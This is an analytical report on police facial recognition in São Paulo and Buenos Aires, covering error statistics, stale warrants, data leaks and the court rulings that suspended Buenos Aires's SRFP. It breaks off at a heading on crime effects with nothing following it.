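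The cases that reach the press are not typical either. Bastos's post attracted attention, Silva had a lawyer friend and a phone, and Melo held a public post. The mother in Salvador was afraid to give her name, and other families may well have said nothing. Police also choose what to publicise. In the three weeks before it stopped Silva, the battalion had posted three successful uses of facial recognition on social media, but it showed no such openness about errors.

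Cases can also be double-counted. Agência Pública mentions a Black psychologist who went to the state assembly's human rights commission after facial recognition wrongly identified her. She could be Melo or somebody else. The two reports of an 80-year-old man in São Paulo may also describe one case.

Some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others. A false match makes a simple news story, because the two faces belong to different people. Someone held for an hour on a cancelled warrant may blame the court and never learn that a camera was involved. These cases include no misuse, because people rarely find out that an official has secretly looked them up.

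Case reports also cannot show how well operators screen alerts. When an operator discards a false alert, no patrol goes out and the press has nothing to report, so the published cases include only false alerts that operators missed. Twenty such cases would be alarming if operators had discarded only 30 false alerts, but much less so if they had discarded 30,000. To make that comparison possible, a police force would have to publish how many alerts its operators rejected, how many people officers released on the street and how many they released at the station.

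## What São Paulo's own figures show

São Paulo publishes two of those three counts. Its transparency reports on Smart Sampa give the number of people guards released in the street and the number police released at a station, but not the number of alerts operators rejected. Neither Buenos Aires nor Mexico City has voluntarily published as much.

The city government, the Prefeitura de São Paulo, has issued two reports. The first covers 21 November 2024, the day Smart Sampa began to look for wanted people, to 21 May 2025. The second, *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, covers the following six months, to 22 November 2025. Both reports sort outcomes in the same way, so the periods are easy to compare.

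| Outcome | Nov 2024–May 2025 | May–Nov 2025 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after an alert | 1,246 | 1,334 | 2,580 |
| Arrests | 1,153 (92.5%) | 1,198 (89.8%) | 2,351 (91.1%) |
| Releases on the spot | 11 (0.9%) | 7 (0.5%) | 18 (0.7%) |
| Releases at a police station | 82 (6.6%) | 129 (9.7%) | 211 (8.2%) |
| of which stale warrants | 53 (4.3%) | 88 (6.6%) | 141 (5.5%) |
| of which registry errors | 6 (0.5%) | 5 (0.4%) | 11 (0.4%) |
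| of which facial recognition errors | 23 (1.8%) | 36 (2.7%) | 59 (2.3%) |

The counts come from the city, and the percentages are shares of all stops in the period. The facial recognition errors were cases in which police took in people with no outstanding legal matter because they resembled someone on the list. The city gives a poor reference photograph as an example of both a registry error and a recognition error, so similar cases may have been counted in either row.

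Press accounts sometimes combine the rows. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes the release of over 8% of those detained to identification errors. That figure covers everyone released at a station, two-thirds of them because of outdated warrants. Recognition errors account for 2.3% of stops, or at most 3.0% if all 18 people released on the spot were also misidentified.

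### More errors after a higher threshold

The share of stops that ended in release at a station rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 comparisons. Most of the increase came from stale warrants.

The rise in recognition errors, from 1.8% to 2.7%, is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in seven. The city expected that raising the similarity threshold from 90% to 92% would reduce errors, but the figures show no such reduction.

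The city raised the threshold in early February 2025, partway through the first period. A chart in the first report splits that period's 23 recognition errors into 17 and 6, apparently before and after the change. Errors therefore fell from about seven a month to fewer than two, which the city called a significant reduction. The threshold stayed at 92% throughout the second period, but errors rose again to six a month. The early improvement may also have come partly from the city's move to stop consulting other databases and check warrants only in the BNMP.

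The city attributes the later errors to a longer list of wanted faces and a larger camera network. The list, which comes from the state's public security department, grew from about 80,000 to 172,000 faces. The network grew from 21,310 cameras in November 2024 to 40,000 in September 2025. Because both roughly doubled, the system could have produced up to four times as many false matches at the same threshold. The increase from fewer than two errors a month to six is consistent with that, although six cases are too few for a precise comparison.

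However, the city decided how long the list would be and how many cameras to use. It left the threshold at 92% as the list grew from 80,000 faces to 172,000, although a threshold that kept errors low with the shorter list could not be expected to do so with the longer one.

The growth also brought only 45 more arrests than in the first six months, an increase of 4%. The guards may already have caught the fugitives who were easiest to find, and the system may have missed others because of its higher threshold. Many of the added names may belong to people who live elsewhere in the state. Half of the 40,000 cameras belong to businesses, residential buildings and homes, and their owners probably didn't install them at a good angle for capturing faces. The reports don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

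Recognition errors were also unevenly spread across the city. In the second period, four police stations in the east (Ponte Rasa, São Mateus, Vila Jacuí and Parque do Carmo) handled 16 of the 36 errors (44%) but only 197 of the 1,198 arrests (16%). Picking out the worst stations after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but it is large enough to justify the city checking the cameras there.

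### Why the city counts no mistaken arrests

In both reports, the city reports zero arrests caused by facial recognition errors. It can do so because it counts people as arrested only if the police formally arrest them after confirming their identity and an active warrant. If guards take a man to a station and the police let him go after checking his fingerprints, the city records him as taken in and released.

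Under that definition, the answer is almost certain to be zero, because the police release anyone they realize they have misidentified and no longer count the arrest. If they don't notice the mistake, they count the arrest as a success.

The reports don't give the length of detention for any of the 211 people released at stations. The retiree whose case AFP and INCLO reported would count as a release, although he spent hours in custody and may see little difference between that and an arrest.

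The arrest count can also include mistakes discovered later. *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026), a column based on an investigation by the news site Núcleo Jornalismo, describes a man whom police arrested at a health clinic, a capture the city celebrated on its YouTube channel. At his custody hearing the next day, the judge discovered that his 2018 warrant was still marked as active although he was already serving his sentence under an open regime. Miguel places him among the 211, but by the city's definitions someone whom a judge frees the next day should count as an arrest.

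A court ordered the state to pay him R$5,000. The state's attorneys had argued that the officers were only doing their duty when they acted on the alert, and they blamed the outdated BNMP.

The city's figures don't cover what happens after people are taken to the police station, so they don't show how many of the 2,351 people arrested were released by a judge within a day because the warrant was no longer valid. Brazil's custody hearings, held within 24 hours of arrest, would be a good place to count such mistakes, since a judge sees everyone the police arrest.

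The city's second report treats the small number of people released on the spot as a sign that the system is highly accurate. But guards cleared only 18 of the 229 people stopped and not arrested over the year, and the share fell from 11 of 93 in the first period to 7 of 136 in the second. The number is low because guards seldom settled the doubt before driving someone to a station, not because few stops were mistaken. Portable fingerprint readers might have spared some of the 59 people with recognition errors the trip.

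### Half the stale warrants were for child support

Of the 141 people held on stale warrants, 71 were on the list for unpaid child support, 27 in the first period and 44 in the second. Brazilian courts can jail parents for one to three months to force them to pay, and a judge suspends the order once they do. These warrants can become outdated quickly, and if a court is slow to update the BNMP, any camera in the network can still flag a parent who has paid.

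The stale warrants also included some for serious crimes. In the second period the police released 12 people listed for robbery and arrested 113 on robbery warrants. They also released five people listed for homicide and five for drug trafficking.

The city blames the judiciary. This is partly justified, because the National Council of Justice manages the BNMP and the city cannot correct the database.

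The city also argues that the trip to the station is necessary because the police can then ask for the record to be corrected. This has some merit, since an uncorrected record could lead to another stop at the next camera. But the person still loses hours because of a clerical delay, and the police could ask the court before sending anyone.

One option would be to keep child support warrants off the live list until a court confirms them. That could have spared up to half of the people detained on stale warrants, but it would have missed some parents who still owed money. The reports don't show how many, because the city counts child support arrests in an "other" category with traffic offences and, in the second report, illegal weapons. That category had 540 arrests in the first period and 595 in the second, about half of the total each time.

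Without a breakdown of the "other" category, residents can't tell how much Smart Sampa is used against violent crime. The largest named categories in the second period were robbery with 113 arrests, drug trafficking with 98 and theft with 90. The police also arrested 38 people wanted for homicide.

São Paulo still looks better than Buenos Aires on stale warrants. They accounted for 5.5% of stops in São Paulo, compared with 44% of the people the SRFP identified in its first six weeks in Buenos Aires. The comparison somewhat overstates São Paulo's advantage, because its figure covers only people whom guards stopped after an operator's check, while the Buenos Aires figure covers everyone the system identified.

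### Colour is missing, and probably describes the wrong person

The city breaks down its results by colour, as white, brown (*parda*), black (*preta*) and, in the second report, yellow and Indigenous. The colour entry is blank for 59% of people arrested in the first period and 49% in the second. Among those with an entry, about 61% in the first period and 58% in the second were brown or black.

Those shares can't show whether the software treats groups differently, because the city doesn't publish the make-up of the watchlist or of the people who walk past the cameras. People with a blank entry may also differ from the rest.

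Information on colour would be most useful for recognition errors, but it is missing for 9 of the 23 people involved in the first period and 27 of the 36 in the second.

Filling in the blanks wouldn't show whom the software misidentifies. The city explains that a blank means the warrant didn't state a colour, so the entries apparently come from the warrants. After a false match, the warrant describes the wanted person, not the person the guards took in. If INCLO's account is right, the 80-year-old Black man whom the cameras confused with a white suspect would appear in the table as white. To find out who is misidentified, the police would have to record the colour of the person in front of them, which they could do when they establish that person's identity before release.

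Sex is less affected, because most false matches occur between people of the same sex. Women made up 6% of those arrested over the year but 12% of the people with recognition errors (7 of 59). This fits NIST's finding that most algorithms confuse women more often than men, but seven people are too few to show that Smart Sampa does too.

### What the operating procedure requires

Under the procedure that the municipal guard approved on 20 May 2025, an operator who receives an alert about a wanted person confirms it and checks the person's data again in the databases. If there is no valid warrant, or the data differ, the operator notes this in the dispatch system and closes the case. Otherwise the operator informs a supervisor, sends the nearest patrol and follows the person on any available cameras. If the patrol finds nobody, or finds someone who doesn't match, the operator records that too.

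Most of these steps concern the warrant and the patrol. Only the comparison of the two faces can catch a false match before a patrol leaves, and the instructions for it consist of little more than the word "confirm". The document refers operators to a separate software manual, which the city did not attach to its report. It is more specific about conduct at the workstation, banning chewing gum, newspapers and, with few exceptions, mobile phones.

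The procedure also emphasises speed. Its first expected result is that operators dispatch every incident in the shortest possible time, and the first possible error it lists is slow dispatch. The list also includes overlooking the exact similarity percentage, but omits sending a patrol after the wrong person. An operator who spends an extra minute comparing two similar faces to avoid a wrongful stop therefore risks the listed error of slow dispatch.

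At least 59 times in a year, an operator approved an alert for the wrong person and the guards in the street did not rule out the match. That is about 2% of the 2,580 stops. It could be a large or small share of the false alerts operators saw.

### What the city does not publish

The reports start with the people guards stopped. They leave out everything before the stop, including the information needed for most measures of a face recognition system's accuracy.

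| Missing figure | Error rate that nobody can compute without it | Where the city could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | False matches per face scanned | A count by the software |
| Alerts raised | Share of alerts that are false | The alert log |
| Alerts rejected by operators | Share of false alerts that operators catch | The notes operators must write when they close an alert |
| Wanted people missed | Share of wanted passers-by whom the software fails to recognise | A test with volunteers whose photographs are on the list |

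The city should already have the material for the second and third rows, because the procedure requires a written note whenever an operator closes an alert and requires staff to report facial recognition incidents to the operations manager. Publishing monthly totals would not identify anyone or help a fugitive.

Missed fugitives are harder to count, because the system leaves no record of a face it failed to recognise. A test would need volunteers to walk past ordinary street cameras at different times of day. The city reports the errors it avoided by raising the threshold from 90% to 92%, but without such a test it cannot say how many more wanted people the system missed as a result.

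The reports also give no error counts for two other uses of the technology, searches for missing people and police investigations. For missing people, the operating procedure sets a lower threshold of 80%, although the first report's main text gives 90%. The city answered 432 official requests from the state's civil police in the first period and 407 in the second, and it credits facial recognition and number-plate reading with helping to identify suspects. It doesn't say how many requests involved a face search, or how often such a search pointed to the wrong person.

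The city began checking a sample of cases to see whether staff follow the procedure. It described this as an improvement in both reports but published no results, not even the sample size or the share of cases with mistakes.

### Growth without a third report

In October 2026 the programme's website had only the first and second reports. At the city's earlier pace, a third, covering the six months to May 2026, would have been published by about the middle of that year. The website also has a running count called the Prisômetro ("prisonometer"), which appears on a screen outside the monitoring centre too. It has fields for fugitives captured, people caught in the act, missing people found and incidents involving vehicles, but none for people released.

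The city's running totals suggest that the system is finding fugitives more slowly. The two reports average about 196 arrests a month. Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026) gave a total of 2,915 fugitives by 26 March 2026, which implies about 138 a month since the end of the second report. In October the total was 3,629, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*, or about 105 a month since March. The monthly rate fell by almost half while the network grew from 40,000 cameras to 50,000.

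A fall in captures could mean that the police have already caught the fugitives who use the city's main streets, that fugitives have learned to avoid the cameras, or that the city changed how it counts. Whatever the reason, fewer correct matches would make errors a larger share of stops unless errors also fell. The lack of a third report is therefore more serious than a late publication would normally be.

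The city defends Smart Sampa by citing arrests for crimes in progress as well as captures of fugitives. Its October announcement counted 6,850 people arrested in the act. Correio da Manhã reports that none of the detentions required the use of firearms. These results are substantial if the cameras were responsible, but an operator can spot a robbery on an ordinary video feed, so arrests in the act are little evidence of the value of facial recognition.

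The search for missing people is a stronger argument for face matching. The city located 39 people in the first period and 63 in the second. It announced a total of 300 in *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital*, published by the Prefeitura de São Paulo in November 2026. Of the 63, the authorities returned 23 to their families and referred the other 40 to police stations, where the police close the missing-person report if someone is well and doesn't want to go home. A family may be greatly relieved to learn that a relative is alive, but some of those 40 were probably adults who had chosen to leave.

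In August 2026, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Jornal francês Le Monde projeta tecnologia do Smart Sampa em cenário internacional* also put public approval at 91% of residents. That support matters in a city where many people fear robbery. How far it extends to the system's errors depends on what the pollsters told residents, and the Prisômetro doesn't show residents any errors.

Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month to run, according to *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa* (Grandi, 2026). At the recent pace of about 105 captures a month, that would be roughly R$95,000 per fugitive if the whole cost were assigned to catching fugitives. The true figure is lower because the cameras also serve other police work, but the city hasn't separated the cost of face matching from the rest.

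### The impact assessment and the leak

The city attached an impact assessment to its first report and said it would soon replace the text. It published an updated version with the second report. The first version therefore shows what the city had promised while guards were making the first 1,246 stops.

In its risk table, the city rated the risk of mistaken identification as medium in one part and low in another. To reduce the risk, it promised regular accuracy tests and a double human check, with approval by trained staff. The results in the two reports include no accuracy test. The operating procedure includes a check by the operator and a comparison by guards in the street, but the operator only has to inform the supervisor, not wait for approval.

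The assessment also listed explicit consent as a safeguard for sensitive data, subject to the legal exceptions for public security. Nobody asks pedestrians for consent, so street cameras rely on those exceptions. More usefully, the city promised to delete images and biometric data within 30 days unless an authority needed them. It also promised to give users only the access their work required and to release data only after an official request.

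The city fell far short of those last two promises. Data on more than 58,000 cameras, including some at hospitals, schools and nurseries, was publicly accessible online for about 11 months. The city confirmed the leak on 20 October 2026. Grandi reports that the city denied any technical failure and suspended the employee it blamed, one of more than 7,500 people with authorised access. Even if the city is right, it is hard to believe that each of so many users had only the access they needed.

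The city then required individual passwords, two-factor authentication and a code by text message for new logins. The assessment had already promised strong authentication.

Two weeks later, Antonelli (2026) reported in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa* that 17,000 cameras belonging to partner companies had been accessible without a password for five days. Some showed areas near the homes of public officials. The city denied that public links existed and attributed the exposure to a leak. Police had opened an inquiry by 13 November, according to *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

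These accounts concern cameras and their images, not the list of wanted faces. Still, the assessment's table rated only one risk as high, a security failure giving unauthorised people access to personal data.

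## What the courts found: Buenos Aires and the cases elsewhere

São Paulo's government chose which figures about Smart Sampa to publish, but in Buenos Aires a judge made two national agencies hand over their records on the SRFP and sent a national police force to examine the system's database. The lawsuit produced evidence the city had never released, some of which contradicted what officials had told the court.

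### ODIA's case against the SRFP

In 2020 the Argentine digital rights group ODIA sued the city through an amparo, a quick court action to protect constitutional rights. It challenged the 2019 ministerial resolution that created the SRFP and Law 6,339, which later added the system to the city's public security law. ODIA argued that the cameras processed the face of everyone who passed in order to find about 46,600 people. The city had never carried out an impact assessment to show that this was proportionate.

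The city argued that ODIA had no right to sue because it had not shown particular harm. According to Liberatori's 2022 ruling, the appeal court rejected that objection in August 2021 because ODIA was defending society's interest in privacy and equal treatment. People rarely find out that a camera has compared their faces with a list, so if only proven victims could sue, courts could not have reviewed most of the system's work.

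Two residents and CELS, an Argentine human rights group, joined the case. CELS cited a ministry note with figures of 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 "false positives", whom CELS described as people detained with no warrant against them. If the groups don't overlap, about 8% of the 1,789 people were false positives. The press probably took its figure of 140 errors from this note.

### Nearly ten million requests

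ODIA asked Judge Roberto Gallardo to suspend the SRFP while the case was pending. The city's prosecutors, who advise the court in such cases, opposed the suspension. They thought the evidence of discrimination was weak and blamed the wrongful stops on errors in CONARC, which the city does not run.

To gather more evidence before deciding, Gallardo sent questions to the security ministry, the ombudsman, the city legislature, the criminal appeal courts and the office that runs CONARC, and ordered an inspection of the police monitoring centre. The city asked for his removal, arguing that nobody in the case had requested this evidence and that he was looking for grounds to suspend the system. The appeal court kept him on the case in December 2021.

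He then asked for two lists. The national justice ministry supplied a list of the people in CONARC, who numbered about 35,000 when the SRFP started and about 40,000 by early 2022. RENAPER, the national registry of persons, supplied a list of the people whose data the city had requested. According to the appeal court's 2023 ruling, the city made 9,392,372 requests between 25 April 2019 and 20 December 2021, and another 507,911 by 9 March 2022.

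The law allowed the SRFP to search only for people on CONARC or people named in a court order. In Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el gran hermano porteño* (2023), Tomás Griffa, a lawyer for CELS, contrasted the number of wanted people, about 40,000, with the data on several million. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* puts the total at almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people.

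The lists contained a lot of personal data, so the plaintiffs' lawyers read them at the court on 7 April 2022. Four days later Gallardo suspended the SRFP. He found that the city had started it without working oversight or an impact assessment, and that the millions of requests looked irregular. The system was already off, so suspending it did the public no harm, but he reasoned that officials wanted to use it again and that a restart could seriously harm people's rights. His order did not affect the city's ordinary cameras.

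### What the experts found in the database

Gallardo also ordered the airport security police, a national force, to seize and examine the SRFP's data. CELS had proposed that force for its technical skill and its independence from the city. The report of 8 July 2022 concluded that the SRFP had errors in the way staff added, changed and removed records. Two city police officers who attended as technical observers agreed with that conclusion, but the city later challenged the report.

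| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 9.9 million | Requests from the city to RENAPER, April 2019 to March 2022 |
| 7,087,359 | Different identity numbers in the requests up to December 2021 |
| 40,689 | Records on the SRFP's watchlist |
| 8,045 | Identity numbers on the watchlist but not in the CONARC files sent to the court |
| 7,414 | Identity numbers in the ministry's file for updating the watchlist but not in those CONARC files |
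| 356 | Watchlist records that somebody deleted by hand |
| 84 | Watchlist records marked "INTERPOL" |

By the experts' count, about a fifth of the watchlist had no match in CONARC. Judge Elena Liberatori, who later took over the case, added the 8,045 and the 7,414 and concluded that the city had searched for 15,459 people without legal grounds. Future of Privacy Forum and CELS repeat that total, but it probably counts many people twice, because the update file fed the watchlist. The true number is likely nearer 8,000, which would still be a serious breach if the CONARC files were complete.

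The experts described the update file as an export from CONARC, so its 7,414 unmatched numbers may reflect differences between copies of the register rather than unlawful searches. For example, an official might have corrected an identity number in one copy but not in another. Checking a sample of the names against court records would have distinguished the two.

None of the 84 Interpol records was in CONARC, and their identity numbers seemed to be foreign. Some photographs carried the watermark of Peru's identity registry. Police may well have had a good reason to look for these people, but the law required an Argentine court order or an entry in CONARC. The only reason listed in 46 of the records was the word "INTERPOL".

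The experts spotted the deletions from gaps in the numbering. When staff take someone off the list in the normal way, the system marks the record as inactive and keeps it. But 356 numbers were missing, so somebody had permanently erased those records, and no one can now check why the SRFP was looking for those people.

Some accounts had names such as "Admin", "Testing" and "temporal" and did not correspond to any real person. The experts also counted 17 accounts with administrator rights. Liberatori treated all 17 as anonymous, although the experts did not quite say that in the answer she quotes.

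Officials had told the court that the SRFP was off from April 2020 because of face masks. The database showed continuous use until 22 March 2020 and occasional use until 12 December. The experts did not establish whether the later entries were tests or real searches.

On the day of the examination, the list still included one man whom no court was seeking. The SRFP would have kept raising alerts for him if the city had switched it back on.

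### The city's account

The city said RENAPER had answered its requests with ordinary photographs attached to identity numbers. In its view, a photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it for recognition, and the city said it had done that only with the small share used for the SRFP. It attributed the rest to everyday use of its agreement with RENAPER, which it considered outside the case.

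Liberatori dismissed this argument and took the expert report as proof that the city had drawn the millions of records to feed the SRFP. The experts' figures suggest otherwise. They reported that 7,049,057 identity numbers on the watchlist were missing from RENAPER's files, but the watchlist had only 40,689 records. The comparison makes sense only in reverse, with about 7.05 million people in RENAPER's files who were not on the watchlist. That leaves about 38,000 people on both, or roughly one in 185 of those whose data the city had requested.

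The dates support the same conclusion. Between 21 December 2021 and 9 March 2022, the city made about 6,400 requests a day. This was more than a year after the last recorded use of the SRFP, so the requests must have served some other purpose. The city also had other ways to get identity data. Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), a resolution by Argentina's federal prosecution service, records that the city joined SIBIOS, the federal biometric identification system, in 2012.

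The evidence shows that the city made an enormous number of requests and didn't account for them one by one, but it doesn't show that the cameras searched for seven million people. The city's agreement with RENAPER covered work for courts and prosecutors and the prevention and investigation of crimes, which could include a great many identity checks. Gallardo thought there were too many requests to be explained by police checks and road accidents. The city could have settled the question by giving the reasons for a sample of requests, if anyone had recorded them.

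Press reports drew a more alarming conclusion. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* lists politicians, union leaders, judges, business people and journalists among those whose data the city had obtained. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court* says that the city used the system to track such people. Their names in RENAPER's files don't prove this, because the requests covered roughly one in six people in a country of about 45 million, and many public figures would be among them by chance. A log showing who asked for a judge's photograph, and when, would be much better evidence of spying.

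### The city's claims about errors

The city told the court that the SRFP had produced no false positives since technicians adjusted it in September 2019. It attributed any remaining mistakes to CONARC or to the courts that enter its data. It also said that when an alert was wrong, the officer let the person go within minutes and never took them to a police station.

The ombudsman and the head of the office that runs CONARC both described wrongful detentions in later reports. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises the court's findings as a pattern of detentions lasting one to three hours, though Guillermo Ibarrola had spent six days in custody over another man's warrant. In one of the court's examples, eight police officers arrested a woman at a railway station in July 2019 on a warrant that had expired years earlier.

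If "false positive" means only a false match, there may have been none after September 2019, though the city produced no test results to support this. Liberatori refused to consider the software separately from its list. The SRFP relied on CONARC, so the city had to deal with CONARC's errors before sending police after anyone, even though another government runs the register.

Some of the city's other arguments were weaker. It said that the system had no error threshold because it compared biometric data and not resemblance, but in the same filing it described alerts as depending on the similarity settings. It also relied on an ISO 9001 certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, but that standard covers how an organisation manages quality, not how often software confuses two strangers. An agreement for an audit by the University of La Plata dated from April 2021, when the SRFP was already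 off, and the city never gave the court a final report.

ODIA calculated that the system was only 54% effective, but that figure is probably too low. The city pointed out that police make their stops in front of the cameras, so one person can set off several alerts while officers check documents.

The city also said it had helped remove minor offences from the register, cutting it from 46,000 records to 19,000. The experts found 40,689 records on the watchlist in 2022, though some may have been inactive.

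Outside court, the city's deputy head of government, Emmanuel Ferrario, called the affair a cheap operation by the Kirchnerists, the city government's political opponents. El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* quotes him as saying that facial recognition had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists. The city's own filing gives a total of 2,048 people, including some wanted for property crimes, drug offences and fraud.

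### How Gallardo lost the case

The city asked for Gallardo's removal a second time after he suspended the SRFP, and the appeal court refused again. But the city had also appealed the first refusal to the Superior Court of Justice, its highest court, which removed him in July 2022, within days of the expert report.

CELS points to the timing, since the experts had just given the judge what he needed for a final decision. But the city had made its challenge months earlier, before anyone knew about the millions of requests. The Superior Court did not annul what Gallardo had done, so the suspension and the expert report stood.

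The court office assigned the case to Liberatori by lot. The prosecutors later argued that the case belonged in a different court under the rules and that her ruling was void. The appeal court found that the prosecutors had raised this objection too late and that the office had used the same method throughout the case.

### What Liberatori struck down and what she left standing

Liberatori ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 September 2022. She declared the article of the 2019 resolution that set up the SRFP unconstitutional, because the city had introduced the system without the legal safeguards for residents' personal rights. She annulled everything the ministry had done with it without a verifiable court order. She also barred the city from restarting it until the legislature's oversight commission, which had never met, and the ombudsman could both do their work.

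The judge objected to how the city had introduced the system and wrote that the SRFP itself was not the problem. She did not strike down Law 6,339 or hold that live facial recognition is always unconstitutional.

The judge's reasoning lists more requirements than her orders do, adding a register of video surveillance data, an impact assessment and a public debate. Future of Privacy Forum presents these three as mandatory, but the order on restarting the system names only the oversight bodies. The impact assessment is the most doubtful requirement of the three. Marval's *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that the court called it an internationally recognised good practice and that the duty to carry one out was still in a draft bill. The prosecutors had argued that a court could not demand a study that no law required.

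Both sides appealed (Beccar Varela, *Judicial Power of the City of Buenos Aires*, 2022). ODIA and the two residents wanted the judges to strike down the system, while the city wanted it reinstated.

### The appeal ruling of April 2023

On 28 April 2023 the appeal court upheld Liberatori's ruling and rejected the appeals by the city and the prosecutors. It accepted part of CELS's appeal and added two conditions for restarting the system. The oversight bodies must have the software tested to see whether it affects people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city must also explain the system and its rules in the neighbourhood security forums and pass residents' comments to the ministry.

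The testing condition could have a greater effect than the others. The city had told the court that it did not own the software, did not have its source code and could not see what went into programming it. Testers would not need the code, but the supplier or the city would have to allow the test, and somebody would have to pay for it.

The plaintiffs also lost an important part of the appeal when the judges refused to declare facial recognition unconstitutional as such. The judges called that premature because the city had never run the SRFP with all the required safeguards. Elected bodies had chosen this policy, and judges could replace their choice only if they found a clear breach of the constitution or proven harm to rights.

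The residents had asked how many people would have disappeared if the last military dictatorship had owned such a system. The judges found the comparison unfortunate and hypothetical. They reasoned that any public policy could serve a dictatorship and that the safeguards exist to prevent abuse. This is a fair legal answer, but the same judgment had just confirmed that the democratic government switched the system on without those safeguards.

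Under the court's ruling, residents can still ask a judge to decide whether the SRFP is necessary and proportionate in practice if the city meets the conditions and restarts it.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

No public evidence shows that the SRFP has met the conditions. A court set a hearing for February 2024 on the terms for a restart, according to Biometric Update. *Argentina*, a 2025 overview by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes the system as suspended until the safeguards are in place. In March 2026 the city told Amnesty International that court orders required it to keep facial recognition suspended.

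The orders bind only the city of Buenos Aires, and Brodersen reported in December 2025 that similar systems had since been advancing in the provinces. The orders' effect was limited from the start, because Mar del Plata's council was already debating facial recognition when Gallardo issued his suspension.

### São Paulo: a suspension that lasted days

Opponents of Smart Sampa went to court before the city had bought anything. The municipal court of accounts, which audits the city's spending, had already stopped the tender in December 2022 after receiving six complaints. It allowed the tender to resume in late April 2023, once the city had answered 35 points.

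A councillor from the left-wing party PSOL then sued. She argued that the system could discriminate, citing a figure that 90.5% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazilian trials were Black. On 18 May, five days before the auction was due, Judge Luis Manuel Fonseca Pires suspended it. He saw a risk to data protection and a serious threat to fundamental rights, including the danger that the system could reproduce structural racism.

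The city appealed and won almost at once. J1 Diário quotes the appeal judge, Paola Lorena, who found no evidence that video monitoring reinforces social or racial discrimination. The auction moved to 26 May, a delay of three days.

Lorena's decision lifted an interim order and allowed the purchase, but it did not settle whether Smart Sampa was lawful. The case shows how hard it is to challenge a system in advance. Smart Sampa did not exist yet in May 2023, so nobody could have had evidence of its errors. The 90.5% figure covered arrests elsewhere and did not measure whether the software had misidentified any of those people. The plaintiffs in Buenos Aires, by contrast, could point to people whom police had already held by mistake.

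The risk table in the tender documents rated the probability of unauthorised access to personal data as high, more than three years before the camera leaks of 2026. The new version of the tender also required the winning company to submit a report on reducing risks to the data it collected.

In 2018 a court stopped a facial recognition system on Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, and in March 2022 a São Paulo court suspended the metro company's own system. By November 2022 a state appeal court had let the company continue with its contract, accepting that the cameras' only purpose was public security. If other judges follow that reasoning, an operator could escape most of the law's limits by declaring a security purpose, whatever else it does with the images.

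### Paraguay and Mexico: the fight over information

TEDIC has mainly asked courts to make the Paraguayan state explain its cameras. It lost an action, which it dates to 2018, against the interior ministry. The judges accepted a "national security" argument that TEDIC says had no concrete legal justification. Two more actions in 2023 also failed, and the dispute is now before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

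The judges had to decide only whether the public could learn about the cameras, not whether the cameras were lawful. Without that information, it is difficult to challenge the cameras' legality in court. ODIA had a similar problem in Argentina, but partial answers from the ministry gave it enough numbers to start with.

The police's own records weaken the argument for secrecy. They show 137 facial recognition alerts between 2019 and 2023, only one of them in 2023. A system that produces so few alerts is unlikely to depend on keeping its purchase documents secret, and the small number could be a reason to ask whether it works.

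In Mexico, the best-documented disputes have also been about information, and transparency bodies have heard them. InfoCDMX could order C5 to search its files again or release part of a bid, but it had no power to switch off a camera. A federal judge hearing an amparo could go further and suspend an official act. The person who brings the amparo must normally show that the act affects them, which is hard in a state such as Coahuila, where the authorities withheld the camera locations and did not publish who was on the list.

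### What a judge can obtain

A freedom-of-information request depends on the agency that answers it, and in 2019 the Buenos Aires ministry could choose how much to tell ADC and ODIA. Gallardo obtained his main figures from RENAPER and the justice ministry, national bodies with no reason to protect the city. A request to the city's police would not have produced that comparison, and the city might not have kept its own count.

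During the inspection of the monitoring centre, the security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, said on the record that data was loaded automatically, with no room for discretion. Another official said that staff could not simply enter someone's identity number to get their data. Unlike readers of the minister's press statements, the court could check his account against the database, where the experts later found signs that someone had added records by hand.

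Surprise also helped. CELS asked the judge to secure the computers and the records, and he handled the request as a confidential side case. An agency that knows months in advance which files a campaign group wants has time to alter or delete them. In Buenos Aires somebody had already erased 356 records, and more might have been lost with ordinary notice.

The judge asked the experts to trace data between CONARC, RENAPER and the SRFP. They did not send volunteers past the cameras or count how often the software confused strangers, so the largest investigation of a facial recognition system in the region produced no false match rate. They also lacked the evidence to trace who had loaded particular records.

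Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, points out that the appeal ruling did not address how the city bought the software or the trade secrets that came with it. The plaintiffs had not asked the judges to decide either issue, but the two explain why the city could not answer basic questions about its own system. A lawsuit against the purchase might have addressed them.

Court findings can contain mistakes too. Liberatori's total of 15,459 is wrong, and she described the 9.9 million requests as covering less than two years when the dates span almost three. Appeal judges usually review the law more closely than the arithmetic, so a figure can appear in several rulings and many news stories without anyone rechecking it.

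The case was also slow. Liberatori ruled more than three years after the SRFP started, and by then four first-instance judges had handled the file. The pandemic had stopped daily use of the cameras two years before any court did. Without it, the SRFP would have kept scanning underground passengers while the lawyers argued about which judge should hear the case.

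## Effects on crime, on Black residents and on protest

The appeal judges in Buenos Aires left open whether the SRFP would be necessary and proportionate in practice. To decide that, a court would need to know whether face matching reduces crime, whom the police stop because of it and whether it keeps people away from protests. Arrest totals, the figure officials publish most often, do not show any of this.

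### Does crime fall in São Paulo?

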